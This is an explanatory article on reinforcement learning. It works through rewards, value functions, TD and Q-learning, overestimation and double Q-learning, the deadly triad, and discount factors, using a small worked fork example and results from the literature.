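# Reward and learned value in reinforcement learning, and what they mean for an agent's goals

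## What rewards and values are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Nobody shows the program the correct action, and an action's consequences may appear only many steps later. Researchers have used the approach to train programs that play backgammon, Go and Atari games, and they now use it on language models. A reward measures how good the present step is, while a value is a prediction of how much reward will follow from here on. They are easy to confuse because both are numbers and higher is better for both.

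### Agent, environment and policy

Much of the vocabulary here follows Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The *agent* is whatever learns and makes choices, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each time step the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The designer chooses the scale, so an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school.

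The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, with the symbol π. The expression π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In modern systems the policy is often a neural network. An *episode* is one self-contained run, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, after which the task starts afresh. (Some tasks have no natural end. A controller that regulates a chemical plant just keeps going.)

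The same book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the mathematical form. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The chapter treats this as a requirement on the state, rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. An agent may also have an *environment model*, which is knowledge of which states and rewards follow from which actions. An agent with a model can plan by working out where a series of actions would lead before taking any of them, while an agent without one has to rely on what it has learned from taking them.

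Sutton and Barto treat reward as something the agent receives from its environment, even when the machinery that computes it is inside the robot's own body. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still have no control over the formula. In the diagram in Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, revised December 2025), the agent instead computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The equations are much the same either way, but in Murphy's version the reward already expresses the agent's goal, and people disagree about whether a trained agent has that goal.

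### Return and discounting

An agent that grabbed the largest reward on offer at every step would do badly at most tasks, because a good step now can close off better ones later. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, usually with the later ones discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, the first reward has a weight of 1, the second 0.9, and the third 0.81.

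One reason to discount is mathematical. In a task without an end, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity, so the agent has no way to prefer one endless stream of rewards over another. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that stream of 1s has a return of 10. But changing γ can change which behaviour is best.

The return also has a convenient property. Everything after the first term is just the next step's return, discounted once:

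Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

### Values and advantages

Chance may play a part both in the environment and in the policy, so the agent cannot know its return in advance. It can at most know the return to expect, and that expectation is what the field means by value. There are two versions of it. The *state value* is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the state is s, and the agent follows π]

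The *action value* is the expected return for an agent that starts in s, takes a particular action a first, whether or not the policy favours it, and follows π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | the state is s, the first action is a, and the agent then follows π]

Subtracting one from the other gives the *advantage*, which *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) credits to work by Baird in 1994:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

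The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. A positive advantage means that taking the action more often would improve the policy.

### A fork in the road

A small example shows how these quantities differ. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it receives a reward of 3 and the episode ends. If it goes right, it receives a reward of 0 and moves to state S1. From S1 it can only move to S2, again for a reward of 0. Leaving S2 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

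The return for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. So going right has an immediate reward of 0 and an action value of 8.1, while going left has 3 for both. The state values further along are V(S1) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(S2) = 10.

What is the fork itself worth? That depends on what the agent does there. Suppose that it flips a fair coin. Then V(fork) is the average of 3 and 8.1, which is 5.55, and the advantages follow by subtraction:

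| Action | Reward at once | Action value | Advantage (coin-flip policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the fork | 3 | 3 | −2.55 |
| Right at the fork | 0 | 8.1 | +2.55 |
| Onward from S1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Leave S2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The two advantages at the fork cancel. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) notes that in any state the advantages, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero. If an agent went left nine times in ten, V(fork) would be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8.1 = 3.51. The advantage would then be 4.59 for going right and −0.51 for going left, and the weighted sum, 0.1 × 4.59 − 0.9 × 0.51, would again be zero. S1 and S2 each have only one available action, so that action's advantage is zero.

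The step out of state S1 gives no reward, but S1 has a value of 9, which comes entirely from a reward that arrives later.

### The Bellman equation

The state values above came from adding up rewards all the way to the end of the episode. There is a shorter way, which follows from the property of returns above. If a return is the next reward plus the discounted return after it, then a value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is the *Bellman equation*:

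V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × E[r + γV(s′) | s, a]

r is the reward of the next step, and s′ is the state that step leads to. The sum averages over the actions the policy may choose, and the expectation averages over how the environment may respond to each action. The state after an episode ends has a value of 0.

The example passes the check, working backwards:

- V(S2) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10
- V(S1) = 0 + 0.9 × V(S2) = 9
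- V(fork) = 0.5 × (3 + 0.9 × 0) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × V(S1)) = 1.5 + 4.05 = 5.55

Each line uses only one reward and the value of the next state. For a given policy in a finite problem with discounting, the equations for all the states together have exactly one solution, the true value function. An agent can therefore use the Bellman equation to test its estimates. If the two sides differ, at least one estimate is wrong.

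A version for the best possible behaviour replaces the average over the policy's actions with the maximum over all actions, so V*(fork), the value of the fork under an optimal policy, is the larger of 3 and 8.1.

### What each of them depends on

The same fork has a value of 5.55 under the coin-flip policy, 8.1 under a policy that always goes right, and 3 under one that always goes left. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a larger example, a grid of 25 squares in which any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the far edge. Bumping into an edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, the special square has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. Under the optimal policy, the same square has a value of 24.4, because the agent goes straight back to get the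 reward again.

Values also depend on the environment. Suppose a trapdoor on the path from S1 to S2 ends the episode without reward seven times in ten. V(S1) then falls from 9 to 2.7 and the action value of going right falls to 2.43, which makes left the better choice even though the reward for leaving S2 is still 10.

The reward function, the rule that sets the reward for each step, depends on neither the policy nor the agent's knowledge. The rewards an agent actually receives do depend on its policy, since an agent that always goes left will never receive the 10. An untrained agent that has never walked past S2 may well estimate the value of going right at 0, but the reward there is still 10. This independence is a convention of the standard set-up. Sutton and Barto mention rewards that depend on the learning process itself, such as on how much progress the agent is making, and these do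 vary with what the agent already knows.

### Primary rewards, secondary values

Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary. Values are predictions of reward, so they could not exist without rewards, and the only purpose of estimating them is to get more reward. They compare reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how well things are going. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes the same distinction in terms of human goals, where reward represents what a person wants as an end and value represents what is worth reaching because of what it leads to.

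Sutton and Barto hold that values matter most when an agent makes a decision, even though they are secondary to rewards in every other way. If the agent at the fork chose by reward, it would compare 3 with 0, go left, and give up a return of 8.1. Comparing action values sends it right. With correct optimal values, the agent can pick the best action by comparing only the options one step away, because the values already account for long-run consequences.

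The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them. In practice, then, it chooses actions using estimates that may be wrong. Some evolutionary methods, however, never estimate values and instead keep the policies that collected the most reward. In other designs, value estimates shape the policy during training, but the trained policy picks actions without using them.

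### Whose goal?

The standard account of goals in reinforcement learning is Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If the hypothesis is true, a designer can always write the intended goal as a reward function, at least in principle.

It holds only under conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) neither confirms nor refutes it, and sets out instead what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to apply. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to what this rules out, namely goals on which two outcomes are simply not comparable, or on which two goods have no common measure. And *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks no reward function of the ordinary kind, one that looks only at the present step, will do. It is not hard to see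 how this can happen. Say a designer wants a robot to turn the same way at two successive corners and does not care which way, and the state at the second corner holds no record of the first turn. Any reward function that makes left-left and right-right equally optimal must make the two turns at the second corner equally good. But then left-right is optimal as well, and the designer did not want that. (The same paper is encouraging on the practical side: it gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward function for a task exists, and construct one if it does.)

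So the reward may already differ from what the designer wants, and sometimes it should. Sutton and Barto give the example of food. Animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so they evolved to find certain tastes rewarding instead, and this mostly works.

The estimate can also stop matching the reward when the reward changes. Suppose the reward for leaving S2 drops from 10 to 2, so going right is now worth only 1.62. An agent with a model of its environment can recalculate and go left as soon as it learns of the change. An agent that has only stored the estimate of 8.1 will keep going right until it has walked the path again, possibly many times, and revised that estimate.

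Animals show both patterns. Sutton and Barto describe a 1982 experiment by Adams in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. One group made 100 rewarded presses and the other made 500. Adams then used a nausea-inducing injection to make the rats averse to the pellets, and gave them back the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The rats with less training pressed far less than before. The aversion made almost no difference to the rats with more training, which if anything pressed harder. The usual interpretation, which not all psychologists accept, is that the first group still acted on knowledge of what the lever would bring, while pressing had become a habit for the second.

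Reward built the rat's lever-pressing habit, and the habit outlasted the reward. We should not infer the psychology of trained software from a rat, but a similar question applies to both. If an agent's choices follow an estimate of value, do they serve the designer's goal, the goal written into the reward function, or a goal that exists only in the estimate?

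## How values are learned from experience and where they go wrong

An agent that chooses by value relies on estimates, which usually start as arbitrary numbers, often all zeros. The methods for improving them differ in what the agent must know beforehand and how long it must wait before it can correct an estimate.

### Computing values from a model

If the agent has a complete environment model, it can work out the values without taking a single action. The methods that do this go by the name of *dynamic programming*. The agent goes through the list of states, replaces each estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and then goes through the list again. In the version for the best possible behaviour, *value iteration*, the update is

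V(s) ← maxₐ E[r + γV(s′) | s, a]

The estimates in the fork example stop changing after three sweeps if each sweep uses the estimates from the one before. The first sweep gives V(S2) = 10, V(S1) = 0 and V(fork) = 3, because going right from the fork still leads to a state with an estimate of 0. The second raises V(S1) to 9 and the third raises V(fork) to 8.1, as the effect of the reward of 10 moves back one state per sweep.

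For finite problems with discounting, value iteration always converges to the optimal values, and Sutton and Barto consider it quite efficient for what it does. But designers rarely have a complete model. Nobody has one for a robot in a stranger's kitchen. In a board game the rules are known exactly, but the list of states may be far too long. Backgammon has over 10²⁰ of them, so a computer that updated a million states a second would need about three million years for one sweep. (The textbook says "over a thousand years", which is safe enough.)

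### Learning from returns, or from the next estimate

An agent without a model can still act and see what happens. In *Monte Carlo* estimation, it finishes the episode, adds up the return that followed each state, and moves its estimate part of the way toward that return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The update uses no other estimates, so errors in them cannot affect this one. The drawback is that the update has to wait until the episode ends, so a controller that runs a chemical plant continuously would never update anything.

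*Temporal-difference learning* needs only one step. By then the agent knows the reward it received and the state it reached, and it already has an estimate for that state. It uses these in place of the return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The quantity in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, δ. It is positive when the situation one step later looks better than the old estimate implied. Using one estimate as part of the target for another is called *bootstrapping*. Dynamic programming also bootstraps, but it averages over every next state in the model, while temporal-difference learning uses only the next state that occurred.

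Suppose an agent goes right at the fork in three successive episodes, with a learning rate of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and all estimates starting at 0. The true values are 10 for S2 and 9 for S1.

| After episode | V(S2), both methods | V(S1), temporal-difference | V(S1), Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 7.875 |

In the first episode, the temporal-difference agent moves from S1 to S2 with a reward of 0. The estimate for S2 is also 0, so the error is 0 and V(S1) stays at 0. The agent then receives the reward of 10, which raises V(S2) to 5. In the second episode, the target for S1 is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so V(S1) rises halfway to it, to 2.25, and V(S2) rises to 7.5. In the third, the target for S1 is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, which raises V(S1) to 4.5. The Monte Carlo agent has the correct target of 9 for S1 from the first episode.

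### Bias and variance

Monte Carlo does much better here, but the example favors it because nothing in it is random. The temporal-difference targets were too low because V(S2) was too low. This kind of systematic error is called *bias*, and it lasts until the later state's value estimate is accurate.

If the reward for leaving S2 is instead 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, the true values stay the same, but each return from S1 is now 18 or 0 instead of 9. A Monte Carlo estimate with a learning rate of 0.5 jumps up or down after every episode. This scatter is called *variance*, and in a long episode every chance event between the state and the end adds to it. The temporal-difference target for S1 is 0.9 × V(S2). If the learning rate is small, V(S2) comes to reflect many past visits, so the target stays near 9 however the latest episode ended.

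*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) uses a game to illustrate the advantage of temporal-difference learning over Monte Carlo estimation. A player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss nine times in ten. One day she reaches a new position, play moves from there into the bad position, and she wins anyway. Monte Carlo estimation uses only the result of that game, so it moves its estimate for the new position toward a win. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate toward the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is the better judgement because the win came from luck later in the game.

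Sutton pointed out that the same example can be changed so that temporal-difference learning draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when the player has reached it through the new one. The description of the bad position then omits something about the past that affects the future, so it is not a proper state in a Markov decision process. Monte Carlo estimation is less affected by such omissions because it uses the outcomes that actually followed.

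### TD(λ)

An agent does not have to choose between waiting one step and waiting for the end. It could collect two real rewards and then bootstrap from the state it has reached, or collect five. Write G⁽ⁿ⁾ for the target made of n real rewards followed by an estimate. TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in the same paper, amounts to averaging all of these, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

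Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ)[G⁽¹⁾ + λG⁽²⁾ + λ²G⁽³⁾ + …]

At λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the method is the one-step version above, also called TD(0). At λ = 1, all the weight is on the full return, as in Monte Carlo estimation.

Computed directly, this average would again mean waiting for later rewards. So the agent keeps a number e(s) for each state, its *eligibility trace*, which records how recently and how often it has been there. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the current state, and updates every state with the same error:

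V(s) ← V(s) + αδe(s)

If we rerun the first episode at the fork with λ = 0.5, the trace of S1 has shrunk from 1 to 0.45 by the time the reward of 10 arrives. V(S1) therefore rises by 0.5 × 10 × 0.45 = 2.25, halfway between the 0 and the 4.5 in the table.

### Sutton's random walk

Sutton tested which λ learns best from limited data, using a random walk along a row of five states. Each walk starts in the middle state and moves left or right with equal probability until it runs off one end. Ending on the right counts as 1 and ending on the left as 0, without discounting, so the value of each state is the probability of ending on the right. From left to right, these probabilities are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each, tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1, and measured how far the estimates were from the true probabilities.

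In one experiment, Sutton ran the learning procedure on the same ten walks repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. In another, he ran it on each training set only once, starting from estimates of 0.5, and tried a range of learning rates. λ = 1 again gave the highest error, whatever the learning rate, but the lowest error was now near λ = 0.3. One-step learning (λ = 0) did less well here because it passes information back slowly. After a first walk that goes straight off the right-hand end, it changes only the estimate for the last state before the exit.

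Sutton explained the result with repeated presentations by distinguishing between fitting past outcomes and predicting future ones. The λ = 1 procedure fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible. He proved that TD(0), when it sees the same data repeatedly, converges to the values that would be exactly right if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. In the game example, suppose that ten games passed through the bad position, nine of them were lost, and the one win was the only game that came through the new position. The λ = 1 procedure gives the new position a value of 1, matching its record, while TD(0) gives it 0.1, the fraction of games won from the bad position.

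The random walk suits bootstrapping because it has only five states, a separate estimate for each, and no hidden history. Sutton and Barto offer some further support, reporting that temporal-difference methods usually learn faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks that involve chance, and that intermediate values of λ again did best on a walk with 19 states. But as of 2018 nobody had proved that either method is faster in general, and Sutton and Barto were not sure how best to state the question.

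### Learning which action to take

To choose an action by state values, an agent would need to know where each action leads. Action values remove that need, and *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, learns them directly:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate among the agent's possible next actions, whether or not the agent takes that action. A related method called Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. According to Singh and colleagues, an *on-policy* algorithm such as Sarsa updates its values strictly from the actions the agent executes, while an *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning may update them from actions the agent did not take. An off-policy learner can therefore use data from an older policy or from another agent.

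Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. During training, the agent picks a random move one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent keeps falling off when it moves randomly. Sarsa's values account for the random moves, so its agent takes a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Q-learning's values would be right if the agent had stopped exploring.

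### When the estimates converge

The learning rates have to shrink, but slowly. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any bad start, while the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise eventually averages out. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets both requirements. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second, so with random rewards the estimates will fluctuate forever.

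TD(0) converges with probability 1 to the true values of a fixed policy if the learning rate shrinks over time, the value table has a separate entry for every state, and the agent keeps visiting all the states. Sutton's original theorem showed only that the *expected* estimates converge to the right predictions, and it covered only processes that are sure to end, with a small constant learning rate. It did extend beyond tables to estimates that are weighted sums of features, as long as the feature vectors of the different states are linearly independent.

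*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink as above, the estimates are stored in a table, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In the proof, the agent writes each experience on an imaginary card and adds it to a deck. Drawing cards from this deck defines an artificial decision problem whose optimal values are exactly the current Q-values. As the deck grows, the artificial problem comes to resemble the real one, so the Q-values approach the real problem's optimal values.

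The proof does not require the agent to behave well while it learns. Sarsa's values include the effects of exploration, so they reach the optimal values only under the further condition that exploration declines to zero, for instance if the agent chooses at random with probability 1/t at step t.

No real agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and most modern systems replace the table with a neural network. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without the table. The errors described below all come from breaking one of these conditions.

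### States the agent never visits

A Q-learning agent starts at the fork with all estimates at 0 and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it breaks the first tie by going left, it receives 3, its estimate for left rises to 1.5, and it goes left every time after that. It has never reached the 10, and its estimate for going right is still the initial 0. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that it prefers a quick 3 to a later 10, though an observer might conclude that it does.

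The remedy is exploration. The most common method is *ε-greedy* action selection, in which the agent chooses at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent tries the right branch about one time in twenty and eventually finds the reward of 10. Another method is to start with estimates that are too high. If both actions at the fork start at 20, going left once lowers the estimate for left to 11.5, so the agent tries right next. Designers can also add a bonus for states or actions whose values are uncertain.

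Exploration can lower an agent's reward, as the cliff shows, and random moves seldom add up to a long sequence of correct ones. If a reward lies behind ten correct choices between two actions, an agent that chooses at random finds it on average once in 1,024 attempts, and until it does, it has nothing from which to learn a value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) reports results for the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates action values from the pixels of Atari games. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored 0 after training on 200 million frames, the same as random play, while the human comparison score was 4,367.

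A neural network outputs a value for every state, including states unlike any in training, and doesn't indicate which values are guesses. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that these guesses can be wrong even when the training data is perfect. They fitted polynomial curves to the true values at a handful of states. A more flexible curve passed through every one of those points but had larger errors between them. A bigger network therefore doesn't solve the problem on its own, and a critic (the part of some agents that estimates values) can be accurate throughout training and still fail in a new situation.

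### Values of an outdated policy

An agent learns values in order to improve its policy, but those values depend on the policy. When the agent stops flipping a coin at the fork and always goes right, its stored estimate for the fork is still 5.55, although the true value is now 8.1. If V(S1) is already correct, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the estimate to 6.825 after one visit and 7.4625 after two.

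Sutton and Barto describe most of reinforcement learning as alternating between estimating the current policy's values and using those values to improve the policy. Each improvement makes the values out of date. In a finite problem with a known model, this process provably converges to an optimal policy and its correct values. It may not converge when the agent learns its estimates from experience, and in the meantime the agent chooses actions using values that describe an earlier policy.

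The obvious remedy is to keep re-estimating values from fresh experience, with a learning rate that does not shrink to zero. This requires new data after every policy change, and the constant learning rate leaves the estimates noisy. When language-model training uses a critic, the critic also has to be updated as the policy changes.

Agents can also reuse old data by reweighting it, which is called *importance sampling*. Suppose an agent wants the value of always going right and has data from a coin-flipping policy. It gives double weight to each episode that went right and ignores the rest. This works well for one choice, but with ten such choices in a row, each episode has a weight of either 1,024 or zero. The estimate then depends on the few episodes that went right every time, so its variance is very high.

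Q-learning doesn't need this correction, because its one-step target always uses the action with the highest current estimate, no matter which policy produced the data. DQN relies on this when it trains on random samples from its last million stored steps, most of which come from older versions of the policy. However, taking the highest estimate introduces a different error.

### The maximum of noisy estimates

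Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten has an expected value of about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the estimate with the highest error. With only two actions, the expected maximum is about 0.56.

The errors need not be normal or even independent. Van Hasselt and colleagues consider m actions with the same true value and errors that add up to zero, with a mean square of C. They prove that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Errors that add up to zero, and are not all zero, must include a positive one, and the maximum finds it. (This lower bound falls as the number of actions grows, but the typical overestimate rises.)

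Q-learning takes such a maximum at every update and then bootstraps from it, so the excess spreads back to earlier states. In practice, some states' values rise more than others, which can change the ranking of the actions. A uniform rise would leave the ranking unchanged and do no harm. Sutton and Barto give a small example. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers many actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1, so going left is always a mistake. Yet a Q-learning agent at first goes left much more often than right because of errors in its value estimates. B has so many actions that the estimate for at least one of them is nearly always positive.

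The standard remedy is *double Q-learning*, in which the agent learns two sets of estimates from different experiences. One set picks the action and the other evaluates it:

Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α[r + γQ₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)], where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ in s′

At each step the agent updates one set of estimates, chosen at random, and the roles swap when it updates Q₂. If the errors in Q₂ are independent of those in Q₁, an action that is overestimated in Q₁ is no more likely than the others to be overestimated in Q₂, and in the ten-action example the expected result is 0. But when the actions differ in value, this method tends to underestimate the best available value, because Q₁ sometimes picks an inferior action and Q₂ then gives an unbiased estimate of that action's value.

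Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns its policies actually earned, and found overestimation in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training.

They then changed only how DQN computes its targets. DQN uses a second copy of its network for this, the *target network*, which it refreshes only every 10,000 steps. In the new version, Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the target network evaluates it. The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human comparison score is 100%. Double DQN kept all the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN, so this is good evidence that overestimation was hurting DQN's performance. Overestimation did not hurt performance in every game. DQN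 played Pong optimally despite slightly inflated estimates, and on Centipede Double DQN did much worse than DQN, scoring 21% against 63%.

Double DQN only partly fixes overestimation, since the target network is an old copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original idea and trained two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, with each set providing targets for the other. Their method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further. The two sets are still not fully separate, because they share most of one network and draw their samples from the same store of experience. The method also updates its networks half as often as Double DQN, which may explain some of the gain.

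### Instability

Under some conditions, errors in value estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto show this with an example in which a single adjustable number, w, determines the estimates for two states. The estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. This is a simple case of *function approximation*, where states share parameters instead of having separate table entries. The agent moves from the first state to the second and receives a reward of 0. Suppose the next step ends the episode, also with a reward of 0. Both true values are then 0, so w should be 0.

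Suppose w starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. The second state's estimate is 2w, or 20, so the target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the update raises w to 10.8. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, which makes the next target higher. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 22,000. A smaller learning rate would slow this growth but not stop it.

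This happens only if the agent keeps updating the first state and never the second. An on-policy agent must also update the second state. When it leaves that state, it receives no reward, and the error of −21.6 lowers w to 6.48. The estimate shrinks with every complete pass. Off-policy data may include too few steps out of the second state, or none, so the estimate may never be corrected.

A fuller example by Baird, which the textbook reproduces, has seven states and eight adjustable weights. Every reward is 0, and setting all the weights to 0 would give exactly the right values, but the weights go to infinity at any learning rate. This happens even when a dynamic-programming update with a perfect model replaces random experience, so noise is not the cause. The weights converge if the updates follow the distribution of states that the policy itself would visit.

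Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy training can make value estimates diverge. Sutton and Barto call this combination the *deadly triad*. Any two without the third can be stable, although in some contrived cases bootstrapping with nonlinear approximation diverges even on-policy. One remedy is to drop one of the three. Dropping function approximation rules out large problems. Dropping bootstrapping leaves Monte Carlo estimation, which has long waits and high variance. An agent that drops off-policy training can use Sarsa, but it then cannot learn from old experience or learn about several policies at once.

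Other remedies keep all three and change the update. *Gradient-TD* methods follow the true slope of a suitable error measure, which makes them stable with linear approximation, but they need a second set of weights and a second learning rate. *Emphatic-TD* methods reweight the updates to restore the balance that on-policy data would have had. In 2018, Sutton and Barto considered it unclear which methods were best, or even adequate.

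DQN has all three ingredients and relies on its target network to keep learning stable. Keeping the targets fixed for thousands of steps slows the feedback but cannot stop it in the two-state example. With the target network frozen at w = 10, the target for the first state stays at 18 and w climbs toward 18. At the next refresh, the target rises to 32.4.

Even so, DQN learned to play most of the Atari games without its estimates diverging. Training did become unstable on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, but it was much steadier with Double DQN, which also has all three ingredients. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, not the triad, had caused the instability. Their comparison supports this for those two games, but no convergence theorem covers either algorithm with a neural network.

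## How the discount factor changes what is optimal

At the fork, going left gives a reward of 3 immediately, while going right gives 10 two steps later and so is worth 10γ². The two choices have equal value when γ = √0.3, or about 0.55. At γ = 0.6, going right is worth 3.6 and the agent should go right, but at γ = 0.5 it is worth 2.5 and the agent should go left. Each choice is optimal for its discount factor, even though the rewards and the environment are the same in both cases.

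The switching point rises with the length of the wait. If the 10 came 20 steps later instead of two, going right would be best only for γ above 0.94. For a wait of 100 steps, γ would have to exceed 0.988.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), usually called the *effective horizon*. The *half-life*, log 0.5 / log γ, is the delay after which a reward counts half as much. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, advises designers to work out the delay at which only 10% of a reward's weight remains and convert it into real time. The last column does this for a self-driving car that acts ten times a second.

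| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | 10% of weight remains after | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 22 steps | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 229 steps | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 2,301 steps | 3.8 minutes |

Even with a discount factor γ of 0.99, this car gives a collision one minute ahead only 0.2% of the weight it would give an immediate one. If the designer doubled the number of decisions per second without changing γ, the car would look only half as many seconds ahead.

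Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. Together they carry more than a third of the total weight, and a big enough reward can determine the optimal action even from much further away. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives after 50 steps is worth about 5.2 now, which is more than an immediate reward of 3.

### Why the weights shrink exponentially

At γ = 0.5, the agent at the fork prefers the 3. Ten steps before the fork, the values of both options are multiplied by 0.5¹⁰, so the agent prefers the 3 there too. Exponential discounting is *time-consistent*, which means that a plan that is best when the agent makes it is still best when the agent carries it out, unless the agent learns something new.

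*Hyperbolic* discounting gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. With k = 2, an agent at the fork values the 10 at 10/5 = 2, which is less than the immediate 3, so it goes left. One step earlier, it values the 3 at 3/3 = 1 and the 10 at 10/7 = 1.43, so it plans to go right. When it reaches the fork, it goes left instead, although only the time has changed.

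The Bellman equation also fails under hyperbolic discounting, because it relies on the same γ at every step. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so they cannot guarantee finite returns in a task that never ends.

Behavioural research cited in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that people discount more like the hyperbolic agent. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The paper shows that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, observing its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. There is a simpler ambiguity at the fork, where an agent that goes left may have a γ below 0.55, or may have a high γ and receive only 2 for leaving S2.

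### Discounting as a goal and as a learning aid

Sometimes the discount is part of the goal. An investor who can earn 5% a year should value a payment due next year at about 0.95 of the same payment today. A machine with a 5% chance of breaking down permanently at each step should also discount later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, because they are less likely to arrive.

In other cases designers discount because it makes learning easier. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) mention two such reasons, reducing the variance of estimates and making an algorithm converge. Knox therefore distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which is used to judge how well a policy has done, from the one set in the learning algorithm. In the deep reinforcement learning papers Knox had seen, the algorithm's discount factor was usually 0.99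 or less and never above 0.999.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate an environment model from limited data and then plan as if the model were correct. They found that planning with a lower γ can lead to a better policy, even when the policy is evaluated with the higher γ.

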